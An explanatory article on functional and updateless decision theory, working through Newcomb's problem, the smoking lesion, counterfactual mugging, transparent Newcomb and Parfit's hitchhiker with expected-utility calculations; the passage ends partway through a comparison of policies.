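# Functional decision theory, updateless choice and the hindsight objection

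## Newcomb's problem and three theories of choice

Decision theory is the study of how an agent with given beliefs and preferences ought to choose. Competing theories agree about most ordinary choices but disagree when something in the agent's surroundings has already responded to a forecast of what she will do. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed functional decision theory (FDT) for such cases, as a rival to the two established theories, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT). Under FDT, an agent should choose as if she were settling the output of her decision rule wherever anyone runs or predicts that rule.

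### Basic terms

Suppose a commuter decides each morning whether to carry an umbrella. Utility measures how much she values an outcome. Carrying the umbrella is a nuisance, with a utility of −3, and getting soaked has a utility of −10. It rains on 20% of mornings. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of −2 (a 20% chance of −10) and carrying it has −3, so if she knows nothing else about the day's weather, she should leave it.

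The 20% is part of her prior, the probabilities she assigns before she observes anything. Updating means revising those probabilities to account for what she sees, so that the possibilities it rules out no longer count. Suppose the sky is dark on 30 mornings in 100, and it rains on 18 of those 30. If she opens the curtains and sees a dark sky, she excludes the 70 bright mornings, and the chance of rain rises to 18 in 30, or 60%. Leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of −6, so she should carry it.

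A policy maps each possible observation to an action, such as "carry the umbrella if the sky is dark, and leave it if the sky is bright". She can evaluate a policy using her prior probabilities, before she observes anything. Under this policy she loses 3 on each of the 30 dark mornings and 10 on each of the 2 bright mornings that turn wet, for an average loss of 1.1 a day. The average would be 2 if she never carried the umbrella and 3 if she always did. She would make the same choices here if she updated each morning and took the better act, because the weather does not depend on what she would do.

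If she knows she rushes out without looking at the sky, she can ask her flatmate the night before to put the umbrella in her bag whenever the sky is dark. This is a precommitment, an arrangement made before a situation arises that fixes what she will do in it. Her arrangement protects her only from her carelessness and does not affect whether it rains.

### Two boxes and a predictor

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem that divides the theories, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only box B ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor (a being or device that forecasts her choice) has put the million in box B if and only if it forecast that she would take only box B. Its forecasts have been right 99% of the time.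 By the time she chooses, the predictor has already filled box B or left it empty, and has gone away.

| | Box B full | Box B empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under all three theories, she should maximise expected utility (dollars stand in for utility here). The theories differ in which probabilities she should use to work out what would happen if she took a given act.

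CDT evaluates an act by the probabilities of the outcomes it would cause. Joyce (2009), who defends CDT, writes in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* that agents should choose acts that causally promote good outcomes, even when those acts are signs of bad outcomes that they do not cause. Taking box A cannot empty box B, so the agent uses the same probability p that box B is full when evaluating either choice. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of p, so the CDT agent takes both boxes. To show the intuitive appeal of this argument, Yudkowsky (2010) suggests in *Timeless Decision Theory* imagining that box B has no back and that a friend standing behind it can already see whether the million is there.

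EDT uses probabilities conditional on her performing the act, as if she had just learned what she chose. The box is 99% likely to be full given that she one-boxes, and 1% likely given that she two-boxes.

- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

The EDT agent therefore takes only box B. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for the first figure, but this is a slip, since they give $990,000 for their FDT agent on the same probabilities.) With these payoffs, she one-boxes whenever the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate. The one technical exception is an agent who is already certain that she will two-box. She cannot calculate probabilities conditional on one-boxing, because she gives one-boxing probability zero.

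FDT gives the same expected payoffs as EDT, $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, so it also recommends one-boxing, but for a different reason. The agent regards her choice as the output of a decision function, a mathematical function that takes her beliefs and observations and returns an action. The predictor is accurate because it has modelled that function. When she imagines the function returning "two-box", she must also imagine the predictor's model returning "two-box", in which case the opaque box is probably empty.

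Yudkowsky and Soares consider the objection that the agent could decide to one-box, conclude that the box is almost certainly full, and then take both boxes. They reply that this second thought is also an output of her decision function. If her reasoning ended in taking both, the predictor's model of her reasoning would have ended there too. When she imagines acting differently, she only has to imagine an accurate forecast of her act being different as well, which doesn't require believing that any signal travels back in time.

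Causal decision theorists have long answered the observation that one-boxers get rich by saying that the predictor rewards irrational people. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz, a critic of the theory, argues that the real disagreement is about the standard of rationality. Yudkowsky and Soares judge a pattern of behaviour by how well it serves the agent who has it. Schwarz holds that an act can be the rational one even though most people who perform it end up poorer, and the arithmetic above cannot settle which standard is right.

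### What depends on the decision function

Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation between the agent's choice and the forecast subjunctive dependence. Two things are subjunctively dependent when both would be different if the same function had a different output. Their example is a pair of working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, yet anyone who reads 7336 on the first can be fairly sure of what the second shows. If a calculator occasionally malfunctions, the dependence is weaker but still exists, as it does with a 99% accurate predictor. Causal dependence is a special case, since a scribe who copies down the calculator's answer would have written something else had the answer been different. Mere correlation does not count, so if both calculators happen to be pink, their colours are not subjunctively dependent.

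An FDT agent acts on a correlation only when it depends on her decision function in this way, so how the predictor works matters to her as well as how often it is right. Ben Levinstein and Nate Soares give an example in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. Suppose 99% of blue-eyed people two-box, the agent has blue eyes, and she knows that the predictor looks only at eye colour. Her eyes would be blue whatever her function returned, so she takes both boxes.

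The standard example used to separate FDT from EDT is the smoking lesion, a problem from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. It is set in an imaginary world where smoking does not cause cancer. Instead, a lesion causes people to love smoking and also gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer. Of people without the lesion, 1% get the cancer. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and not dying of cancer at $1,000,000, and she cannot tell whether she has the lesion.

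If smokers are almost exactly the people with the lesion, the EDT agent calculates the same values as in Newcomb's problem, $990,000 for refraining and $11,000 for smoking, because smoking would be strong evidence that she has the lesion. She therefore refrains, giving up $1,000 for no gain in health. The CDT agent smokes. The FDT agent also smokes, because the lesion does not model her reasoning and her chance of having it is the same whether her function returns "smoke" or "refrain". The FDT agent thus one-boxes in Newcomb's problem and smokes in this one, a combination that the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper had argued no rational agent could consistently choose.

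Precommitment gives some independent support for treating Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem differently. Yudkowsky points out that even a CDT agent would bind herself to one-box before the forecast if she could, since the binding would cause the predictor to fill the box. She would have no reason to bind herself to abstain from smoking, because that would not remove a lesion. Even under CDT, then, the two problems differ in structure. This does not show that she should one-box if she has not bound herself, and a causal decision theorist will say that she should not.

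The lesion is a poor test of EDT, though. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves call the problem "badly confused" and advise philosophers to drop it. The lesion works by changing what people want, so the agent must somehow choose without knowing her own desires. The statistics also have to come from people who decide in some other way than she does, since in a population of EDT agents nobody would smoke and there would be no correlation to worry about. And EDT has an answer known as the tickle defence. An agent who notices her craving already has the bad news, and smoking adds nothing to it. (The same defence leads to two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, so it is not free.)

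Yudkowsky's earlier paper describes Newcomb's Soda, a version that blocks the tickle defence. Subjects in a trial drink one of two sodas, with an even chance of each. One creates an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, the other for vanilla. Those who drank the chocolate soda receive $1,000,000 after the study, and anyone who eats vanilla ice cream receives $1,000. Among earlier subjects, 90% of those who chose chocolate ice cream had drunk the chocolate soda, and 90% of those who chose vanilla had drunk the vanilla soda. Under EDT, choosing chocolate is worth $900,000 and choosing vanilla $101,000. But the subject has already drunk the soda, and it was not assigned by predicting the choice. An agent who holds the even chance fixed expects $500,000 from chocolate and $501,000 from vanilla, and so picks vanilla.

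Yudkowsky tried both problems on four friends. Three were one-boxers, and all four settled on vanilla, one after first answering chocolate. He admits the sample is tiny, but it suggests that the combination FDT recommends comes naturally to some people, and that one-boxing does not make someone an evidential decision theorist.

FDT relies on logical counterfactuals, also called counterpossibles, and there is no agreed account of how to evaluate them. A function that returns "one-box" on a given input does so by logical necessity, so asking what would follow if it returned "two-box" is like asking what would follow if 6288 + 1048 were not 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of such an account the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT, and they work around it by supplying a diagram for each problem that shows what depends on the function.

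### From updateless to functional decision theory

FDT grew out of discussions on LessWrong, a web forum that Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Other members were trying to guess the contents of his unpublished timeless decision theory (TDT). One of them, Wei Dai, wrote *Towards a New Decision Theory* because he saw little hope that TDT would appear soon. The online *Timeline of decision theory* dates his post to 13 August 2009. Dai imagines an algorithm that has its own source code and works out which output, on the input it has received, would make the programs that contain it run best. It never explicitly updates, and programs that its output cannot affect make no difference to the comparison.

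Dai's idea became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). LessWrong's *updateless decision theory* entry defines the best agent as the one whose policy, or mapping from observations to actions, is best as estimated by her prior. Yudkowsky replied to Dai within days with a summary, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, and set out TDT at length in 2010. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2015) identified choosing policies and logical counterfactuals as the two ideas most worth pursuing. The 2017 FDT paper recast this work in terms closer to CDT, and Levinstein and Soares presented the theory to academic philosophers.

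FDT's predecessors, timeless decision theory (TDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT), treat observations differently. In *Let's Discuss Functional Decision Theory*, a LessWrong thread about the 2017 paper, one contributor explains that a TDT agent updates on her current situation, unlike a UDT agent. Another complains that the paper's agent chooses a single action for the observation she has made, when she should choose a whole policy. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer the policy version, but that the difference does not matter for the problems they discuss.

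In the opaque Newcomb problem it makes no difference, because the agent sees nothing that reveals the forecast. It does make a difference when she can see what the predictor has done, especially in Bomb, a case where FDT appears to recommend an act that she knows will kill her. Whether that recommendation is defensible depends on whether FDT is supposed to judge a plan she could have made in advance or an act in a situation she already knows.

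## Judging a choice before or after learning one's situation

An agent can judge a plan in advance or an act on the spot, and these ways of choosing differ on two independent questions. The first is whether she compares her options using her prior or the probabilities she reaches by updating on what she has observed. The second is what she imagines varying: a physical act, the output of her decision function for the observation she has just made, or a whole policy. FDT does not give a single answer to either question. Abram Demski, who defends theories of this family, describes it in a comment on William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) as an umbrella term whose vagueness was partly deliberate.

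### Where each theory stands

CDT and EDT agents both update their probabilities on what they observe, then compare the physical acts available to them. An FDT agent instead compares the possible outputs of her decision function. This leaves open whether she should first discard the possibilities her observation rules out, and how many of the function's outputs she should vary at once.

Call the simplest version the naive formulation ("naive" is only a label). The agent starts from the situation she is in and evaluates one action there as the output of her decision function. It has two variants:

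- In the updating variant, she holds the observed facts fixed. She discards every possibility that her observation excludes and compares outputs across what remains.
- In the non-updating variant, she does not hold them fixed. She keeps every possibility at its prior weight and asks how all of them would go if her function returned a given action for this observation. If the observed fact itself depends on that output, as it does in a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, the fact varies as well.

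Under the updateless formulation, the agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility on her prior and then acts on it, whatever she observes. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the rule formally. For every possible mapping f from inputs to outputs, the agent calculates

EU(f) = the sum, over all possible histories E of the world, of M(f, E) × U(E).

Here M(f, E) is the probability of the history E if she implements f, and U(E) is its utility. She finds the mapping f* with the highest expected utility, and when she receives an input X, she returns f*(X). The search does not use X, so an agent who remembers f* never needs to calculate another expected utility.

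| What she varies | Using updated probabilities | Using prior probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| A physical act | CDT, EDT | |
| Her function's output for the present observation | TDT, updating variant | Non-updating variant |
| A whole policy | | Updateless formulation |

The two empty cells each describe a way of thinking that is easy to mistake for the updateless formulation.

Dai's original theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* is a form of the non-updating variant, since his algorithm seeks the best output for the one input it has received. He assumed that choosing the best output for each input separately would produce the best overall policy. He later found an apparent counterexample and switched to optimising the whole mapping from inputs to outputs, which is the rule McAllister states. The two approaches can lead to different choices when copies of an agent see different things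 and need to coordinate, for instance when one copy learns that she is a prison guard and the other that she is an inmate. They lead to the same choice in problems with only one possible observation.

### Counterfactual mugging

The standard test of whether an agent should use her prior comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an imaginary being that predicts people reliably and never lies, tells the agent that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks her for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it predicted that she would pay on tails. She knew nothing about the game until the coin had landed.

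Nesov rules out the ordinary reasons for paying. Omega will never come back, so paying gains her no reputation, and it will change nothing else in the world. He also stipulates that the coin is deterministic. Otherwise a believer in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics could say that the coin landed heads in another branch of the universe, where another version of her collects the money.

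| | Coin lands tails | Coin lands heads | Expected value on the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| She pays on tails | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| She refuses on tails | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before she learns how the coin landed, paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. Once she knows it landed tails, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0.

A CDT agent refuses because handing over the money causes no benefit. An EDT agent also refuses because, once she knows the coin landed tails, paying is evidence only that she will be $100 poorer.

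An agent who uses the updating variant of FDT recognises that Omega's forecast of whether she will pay depends on her decision function. But the forecast affects her money only if the coin lands heads, and she has already given heads a probability of zero. She therefore compares −$100 with $0 and refuses. Subjunctive dependence was enough to make her one-box in Newcomb's problem because the forecast determined the contents of a box she had not seen inside. Here the forecast determines a payment she knows she will not receive.

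An agent who uses the non-updating variant keeps the probability of heads at 50%, so paying has an expected value of $4,950 and she pays. The updateless formulation gives the same result, because Omega's request is the only observation that calls for a choice, and picking a policy therefore amounts to picking a response to the request. So of the two questions, only the one about which probabilities to use changes the answer here.

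A TDT agent updates on her situation, so she should refuse to pay, but the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* lists TDT's answer as undefined. The same entry reports Yudkowsky's argument that she should pay if the game recurs, because paying now makes a prize in the next round more likely. That is a good reason to pay in a repeated game, and a CDT agent could accept it too, but Nesov's game happens only once.

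Omega does not need to be a perfect predictor. Dai works through the same problem (with the sides of the coin swapped) and requires only that paying make a forecast of payment more likely by a large enough margin. With Nesov's stakes, if Omega's forecasts are right with probability q, paying is worth $5,000 × q − $50 on the prior and refusing is worth $5,000 × (1 − q). Paying is therefore worth more whenever q is above 50.5%.

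A commenter under Nesov's post tried to make paying seem more intuitive with an analogy. A company is selling $100 tickets for a $10,000 prize. You are out when its van reaches your house with only two tickets left, so your friend Bob buys one for you. It loses, and Bob asks for his $100. Some commenters said they would owe him the money, and most people would probably agree. Others pointed out that you have a long friendship with Bob and a reason to want him to do the same again. It is also unclear whether Bob would have kept the prize if he had thought you wouldn't repay him. Nesov designed his problem to exclude friendship and future favors, so the feeling that you should repay Bob is weak evidence that you should pay Omega.

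### Two ways to look back at a commitment

CDT and EDT agents would agree to pay if asked before the toss, but they refuse when Omega asks afterward. LessWrong's entry on updateless decision theory therefore describes both theories as dynamically inconsistent.

Nesov describes how an agent with advance notice could bind herself by signing a contract with a third party under which she forfeits $1,000 if she refuses to pay Omega. If the coin then lands tails, the contract makes refusing cost $1,000, while paying costs $100, so she pays no matter which decision theory she follows. In the actual problem, she never had the chance to sign a contract. She can only think about the commitment she might have made, and she can do so in two ways that give opposite answers.

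She might ask, "Given what I now know, which commitment do I wish I had made?" She knows the coin landed tails. A commitment to pay would have cost her $100 and earned her nothing, so she wishes she had committed to refuse. This thought belongs in the bottom left cell of the table, since she is judging a whole policy by her updated probabilities. A homeowner thinks the same way when, after a year without a fire, she wishes she had not bought insurance.

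Or she might ask, "Which commitment was best given what I knew then?" She could have known only that the coin was fair, and on that basis a commitment to pay was worth $4,950. Under the updateless formulation, she should act on this answer. The homeowner can likewise accept that the insurance was worth buying, even though she never made a claim.

The two thoughts are easy to confuse. One of Nesov's commenters argues for paying by imagining the other outcome, in which Omega says that it would have given you $10,000, but it simulated you on tails and you refused to pay. The commenter argues that you would certainly wish you were the sort of person who pays. Since the two outcomes are equally likely, you should want to be that sort of person now, which means paying when Omega asks. Another commenter objects that the outcomes are no longer equally likely, because the coin has landed.

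The objection is correct about the agent's present evidence. The regret in the imagined story is the first kind of looking back, done by someone who saw heads. People who see heads wish they had committed to pay, while people who see tails wish they had committed to refuse, so regret alone is not enough to determine which policy was better. The agent has to weight the two regrets by the prior probabilities of heads and tails to compare them. The two sides disagree about whether she should still care about those weights once she knows the result.

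MacAskill writes that it does not seem compelling to judge a decision-maker by how well she does in possible worlds she is not in. Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, hold that agents should act as they would ideally have precommitted to act. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) takes an intermediate view, keeping this advice but treating it as "cooperating with your past self", a consideration from outside decision theory. Agreeing that the commitment was good does not by itself settle whether the later act is rational.

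### Hindsight reasoning

Hindsight reasoning is a third way of looking back. It means justifying an act in a known situation on the grounds that being disposed to act that way would have changed how the situation arose. This requires a case where the disposition helps to produce the situation. Counterfactual mugging is not such a case, because the coin would have landed tails whatever the agent was disposed to do.

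Imagine a baker whose forecasts about her customers are right 99% of the time. Each morning she leaves a $20 cake outside the door of every customer she predicts would leave out $5 for her if he found no cake. One customer finds no cake but leaves out $5 anyway, reasoning that someone who would pay in this situation would almost certainly have found a cake. He can see that paying loses him $5, and he defends it by appealing to an outcome that did not occur.

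An updateless customer would also put out $5, but for a different reason. On the prior, the policy of paying on an empty doorstep is worth 0.99 × $20 − 0.01 × $5 = $19.75 a day. The policy of keeping the money is worth $0.20 a day, from the rare mornings when the baker wrongly forecasts that he would pay. He accepts that his policy loses $5 this morning, and he counted such losses when he chose it.

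The two ways of thinking can also lead to different acts. Suppose the baker bakes on only one day in ten and her customers cannot tell which day. The paying policy now costs $5 on each of the other nine days and loses about $2.50 a day on average, so an updateless customer does not pay. Someone who thinks only about how his disposition could have led to a cake on the doorstep may still pay, because he has not asked how often the same disposition would cost him money for nothing.

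The non-updating variant of FDT comes closest to hindsight reasoning. The agent begins with a situation she has already seen and lets that situation vary with her output. But she weights the alternatives by her prior, which the customer who reasons from hindsight fails to do.

### How an updateless agent uses evidence

The word "updateless" suggests an agent who ignores what she learns, and descriptions of the theory sometimes encourage this reading. *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010), a LessWrong explainer, describes the essence of the theory as giving up conditioning on observations and choosing the action that maximises unconditional expected utility. Someone who takes that literally might look for the single physical act that does best on the prior, which corresponds to the empty cell at the top right of the table.

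MacAskill objects to this kind of choice. Demski had told him, in a comment on a draft, that FDT is supposed to do well by expected utility on the prior that defines the decision problem, a standard known as prior-optimality. MacAskill replies with an example in which he chooses between an avocado sandwich and a hummus sandwich. His prior was that he prefers avocado, but he has since tasted both and found evidence that he prefers hummus. He argues that the avocado sandwich does best on the prior and that FDT, as he understood it from the paper, would recommend it, but that he should obviously choose hummus.

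Demski answers that, judged by the prior, the best policy is to take whichever sandwich you turn out to like. Liking hummus and liking avocado are different states of information, and a policy can assign a different choice to each. For example, suppose there was a 70% prior chance that he would prefer avocado, and that the sandwich he prefers is worth 10 to him and the other is worth 6.

| Policy | Expected utility on the prior |
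|---|---|
| Always take avocado | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8 |
| Always take hummus | 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 10 = 7.2 |
| Take the one he likes | 10 |
| Take the one he does not like | 6 |

MacAskill compares only the policies in the first two rows. An updateless agent considers all four and eats hummus. An agent who uses the non-updating variant also eats hummus, because the output she varies is her response to having tasted both and liked hummus, which doesn't affect what she eats if she likes avocado. Demski's reply therefore answers the example, although MacAskill has reason to complain that the 2017 paper never states prior-optimality as its standard. The reply does not show that an updateless agent always chooses as an updating agent would, and Demski does not claim this.

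The two agents are certain to agree when a problem meets two conditions:

- Her policy does not affect how likely she is to make each observation.
- What she would do after one observation does not affect the outcome in cases where she makes a different one.

Write P(x) for the prior probability of observing x and f(x) for the act that policy f assigns to it. When both conditions hold, the expected utility of the policy is

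EU(f) = the sum, over all observations x, of P(x) × (the expected utility of doing f(x), given x).

Each observation has its own term in the sum, and the agent can maximize each term without changing the others. The weight P(x) is the same whatever she does, so the best f(x) is the act with the highest expected utility given x. An updating agent who has observed x would choose the same act. If P(x) is zero, the term is zero whatever the act, so the calculation doesn't determine what to do on observing x. The commuter's choice about her umbrella meets both conditions, since neither the sky nor the rain depends on her plans.

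Counterfactual mugging violates the second condition, because the payment on heads depends on what she would do on tails. Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes violates the first, because what she sees depends on what she would do on seeing it. The two agents can still agree when a condition is violated. If Omega offered only $60 on heads, paying would be worth 0.5 × $60 − 0.5 × $100 = −$20 on the prior, and both agents would refuse. They disagree only when the gain in other cases outweighs the loss in this one, which with a fair coin and a reliable Omega requires a prize above $100.

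Demski explains the contrast using game theory. A strategy can be best for a game as a whole, and it can also be subgame-optimal, meaning best from each later point onwards. He describes UDT as requiring the first but not the second. Paying Omega is part of the best strategy judged before the coin toss, but it is not the best move once the coin has landed tails.

Dai included an example in his original post to show that his theory can reproduce ordinary learning. An urn contains five red balls and five white ones. Someone draws the balls one at a time without replacement, and before each draw the agent states a probability that the ball will be red. She earns a logarithmic score, which rewards her for putting a high probability on the colour that comes up. The policy with the best average score, over all possible orders of the balls, is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are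 red. In the run that Dai prints, the first two balls are red, so her probability falls from 50% to 44% and then to 37.5%. Her probability rises to 43% after the third ball, which is white. She never applies a rule for updating, but she gives the same answers as an updating agent, because her answer after one sequence of draws doesn't affect her score after a different one.

Nesov's commenters argued over a harder example. One of them invented No-mega, a being that asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Another took "updateless" to mean that an agent must fix her policy and never revise it. He or she concluded that the agent's response to Omega would have to rest either on an outdated prior or on the knowledge that the coin had landed tails. The reply was that an updateless agent can act differently in different situations, as long as she does in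 each what her past self would have precommitted to do there.

She still cannot ignore No-mega once Omega turns up, because No-mega's payment depends on how she would respond to Omega, which violates the second condition. Let p be the prior chance that she meets No-mega and 1 − p the chance that she meets Omega. A policy of paying Omega has an expected value of (1 − p) × $4,950, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of p × $10,000. Paying is better only if p is below about 33%. The commenter who first did this calculation got 9/29, or 31%, after entering the $100 as $1,000. An updateless agent who thought the two beings were equally likely would refuse to pay Omega.

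## What the FDT formula says about observations and policies

The 2017 paper defines FDT with a formula. The formula and the worked examples suggest that FDT is the non-updating variant, rather than the updating variant or the updateless formulation. Other passages are less precise, however, and the policy version that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer needs a different formula.

### The three formulas

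In the formulas below, P is the agent's probability distribution, x is what she has observed, and a is an action she can take. V is the utility of the outcome, and E(V | …) is its expected value given whatever follows the bar.

- EDT(P, x) = the action a that maximises E(V | OBS = x, ACT = a)
- CDT(P, G, x) = the action a that maximises E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)
- FDT(P, G, x) = the action a that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

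OBS and ACT are the variables for what the agent observes and what she does. When "OBS = x" follows the conditioning bar, she conditions (updates) on her observation. An EDT agent conditions on her act in the same way.

G is a graph whose arrows show which variables depend on which. The "do" operator, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sets a variable to a chosen value. The agent then recalculates every variable she can reach from it by following arrows, and leaves the rest alone. In a CDT agent's graph, the arrows stand for physical causes. In Newcomb's problem no arrow leads from her act to box B, so do(ACT = one-box) does not change the probability that the box is full.

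An FDT agent's graph also has variables for the outputs of mathematical functions, including FDT itself. The "FDT(P, G, x)" inside the do operator names one such variable, which stands for whatever FDT returns when its inputs are P, G and x. The agent can name this output without knowing what it is, so the formula is not viciously circular. The agent sets the variable to each available action in turn, follows the arrows, and picks the action with the best result.

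EDT and CDT agents hold the observation x fixed as a fact about the world, whereas in the FDT formula x appears only as an input to the agent's function. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that a CDT agent who sees y instead of x conditions on something different, while an FDT agent sets a different variable. If an FDT agent sees a full box, she asks what would follow if her function returned "one-box" on the input "full". Her observation determines which output she varies, but in this non-updating variant of FDT she compares the results using her prior.

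*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) also takes FDT to leave out conditioning. It adds a node to the graph for the mechanism behind each variable, and the mechanism behind a decision is the agent's decision rule. An FDT agent, as the paper defines it, sets this rule without conditioning on any observation. The paper argues that a CDT agent who did the same would act like an FDT agent in some problems where the two theories normally disagree. Its definition of FDT goes further than the 2017 formula, because a decision rule covers every possible observation and so setting it means choosing a whole policy.

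### Where the paper leaves room for doubt

Before they give the three formulas, Yudkowsky and Soares define expected utility for all three theories at once:

EU(a) = the sum, over all outcomes o, of P(a ↪ o; x) × U(o).

Here U(o) is the utility of outcome o, and P(a ↪ o; x) is the probability of o in the hypothetical scenario where the agent does a after observing x. The theories differ in how she should construct that scenario. The probabilities include x in all of them, so a reader could reasonably conclude that an FDT agent only imagines scenarios in which she has observed x, which would make her an updating agent. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games*, a LessWrong post from 2025, raises this doubt and then assumes the non-updating reading for the sake of argument.

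The paper adds to the confusion in the transparent Newcomb problem, where the agent can see inside both boxes, by including "OBS = full" in the expression that the FDT agent maximises. The general formula has no such term. If she conditioned on it, she would treat the box as full whatever she chose. The calculation that follows does not use the term, since it includes a case where the predictor errs and she finds the box empty. The term may be left over from the EDT and CDT calculations just before it.

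Yudkowsky and Soares are clearer in the text around the formula, where they write that their FDT agent, Fiona, "does not react to observations by conditioning her distribution". When she sees a full box and imagines taking both boxes, she imagines a world in which she would probably have seen an empty box.

They describe Fiona in the same way when she faces blackmail. A blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret, costing Fiona $1,000,000, unless Fiona sends the blackmailer $1,000. The blackmailer runs it only if she predicts that Fiona will pay. Suppose there is a 0.09% chance that she wrongly predicts payment from someone who would refuse. Refusing then costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average, while an agent who pays always gets blackmailed and loses $1,000. Fiona therefore refuses, even after she has received the letter and the program is running.

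If the chance of error were 0.11%, refusing would cost $1,100 on average, and she would pay. (The paper prints 0.011%, but at that rate refusing would cost only $110.) An agent who conditioned on the letter would pay in both cases. An agent who considered only that people who refuse don't get blackmailed would refuse in both. Fiona's answer changes with the error rate because she weights the possibilities by their prior probabilities.

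### Transparent Newcomb under both readings

The transparent Newcomb problem comes from Gary Drescher's 2006 book *Good and Real*. Box A holds $1,000, as before. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in box B if and only if it forecast that the agent would take only box B on seeing both boxes full. It is right 99% of the time. The agent sees two full boxes.

The predictor forecasts what she would do if she saw B full, whether or not she ever does. MacDermott and colleagues draw a separate graph for a version in which the predictor forecasts what she will actually do. An accurate forecast may be impossible in that version. Suppose she takes both boxes if B is full and only B if it is empty. If the predictor forecasts that she will take only B, it fills B and she takes both. If it forecasts that she will take both, it leaves B empty and she takes only B.

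In Drescher's version, an agent who uses the non-updating variant compares two outputs for the input "full". If the output is "one-box":

- There is a 99% chance that the predictor forecasts this and fills box B, so she gets $1,000,000.
- There is a 1% chance that it errs and leaves B empty. She then takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

This is worth $990,000 + $10 = $990,010. If the output is "two-box":

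- There is a 99% chance that the predictor leaves B empty, so she gets $1,000.
- There is a 1% chance that it errs and fills B, so she gets $1,001,000.

This is worth $990 + $10,010 = $11,000. She therefore takes only box B.

An agent who uses the updating variant treats the full box as fixed. One-boxing gives her $1,000,000 and two-boxing gives her $1,001,000, so she takes both boxes, as CDT and EDT agents do.

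| Output on seeing a full box | Value on the prior | Value once she has seen the full box |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $990,010 | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | $11,000 | $1,001,000 |

The updating variant fits poorly with the rest of the paper. When the agent considers two-boxing, she has to suppose the predictor has made one of its rare mistakes. If the predictor were perfect, she would be conditioning on an impossible combination, a full box and a function that returns "two-box", and the formula would give two-boxing no value at all. Yudkowsky and Soares criticise CDT agents for imagining that reliable predictors fail exactly when the agents choose, and the same criticism would apply to an updating FDT agent.

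She would also have a reason to avoid information. Suppose she can buy a blindfold before the predictor makes its forecast, and the predictor will take this into account. With the blindfold, she faces the ordinary Newcomb problem, one-boxes, and expects $990,000. Without it, she will two-box on seeing a full box, so she expects $11,000. She should therefore be willing to pay up to $979,000 for the blindfold. Yudkowsky and Soares criticize EDT for a similar willingness. Under the non-updating variant, seeing the boxes is worth $10 to her, because it lets her take box A when B is empty.

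None of this shows that leaving the $1,000 behind is rational. Schwarz holds that she should take both boxes, because doing so guarantees her $1,000 more. As in the original problem, he does not think one-boxers' greater wealth makes their choice rational.

The philosopher Derek Parfit's hitchhiker problem has the same structure. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver will take her to the city if she agrees to pay $1,000 once they arrive. The driver can't enforce the agreement but detects lies with 99% accuracy. The agent considers being left to die as bad as losing $1,000,000. She has now arrived in the city and must decide whether to pay.

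Once she is there, paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs nothing, so an updating agent refuses. Under the prior probabilities, an agent who would pay has a 99% chance of paying $1,000 and a 1% chance of being left behind, for an average loss of $10,990. An agent who would refuse loses $990,000 on average. Each payoff is $1,001,000 lower than its counterpart in the transparent Newcomb problem. Since the difference is the same for every payoff, it doesn't affect the choice.

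Many people would nevertheless pay the driver and take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that intuitions about such cases are unreliable. They also suggest that paying may seem right because the driver has saved the agent's life. Someone who values gratitude or keeping promises has reason to pay under any of the three theories, so the intuition that paying is right gives FDT little support.

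### Choosing one output or a whole policy

The formula has Fiona vary her function's output for the single observation she has made. In their footnotes, Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version in which she sets the function as a whole, choosing a policy and then looking up what it tells her to do. Written out, the rule would be:

π* = the policy π that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, –) = π)), and on observing x she does π*(x).

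The dash marks where the observation would go. Soares and Fallenstein had already called this approach "policy selection". It is updateless only if the agent also compares the policies using her prior.

The footnotes say the change matters only in certain problems with several agents. In the transparent Newcomb problem, the agent has four policies to compare:

| If box B is full | If box B is empty | Expected value on the prior |
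|---|---|---|
| Take only B | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take only B | Take only B | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take only B | $10,010 |

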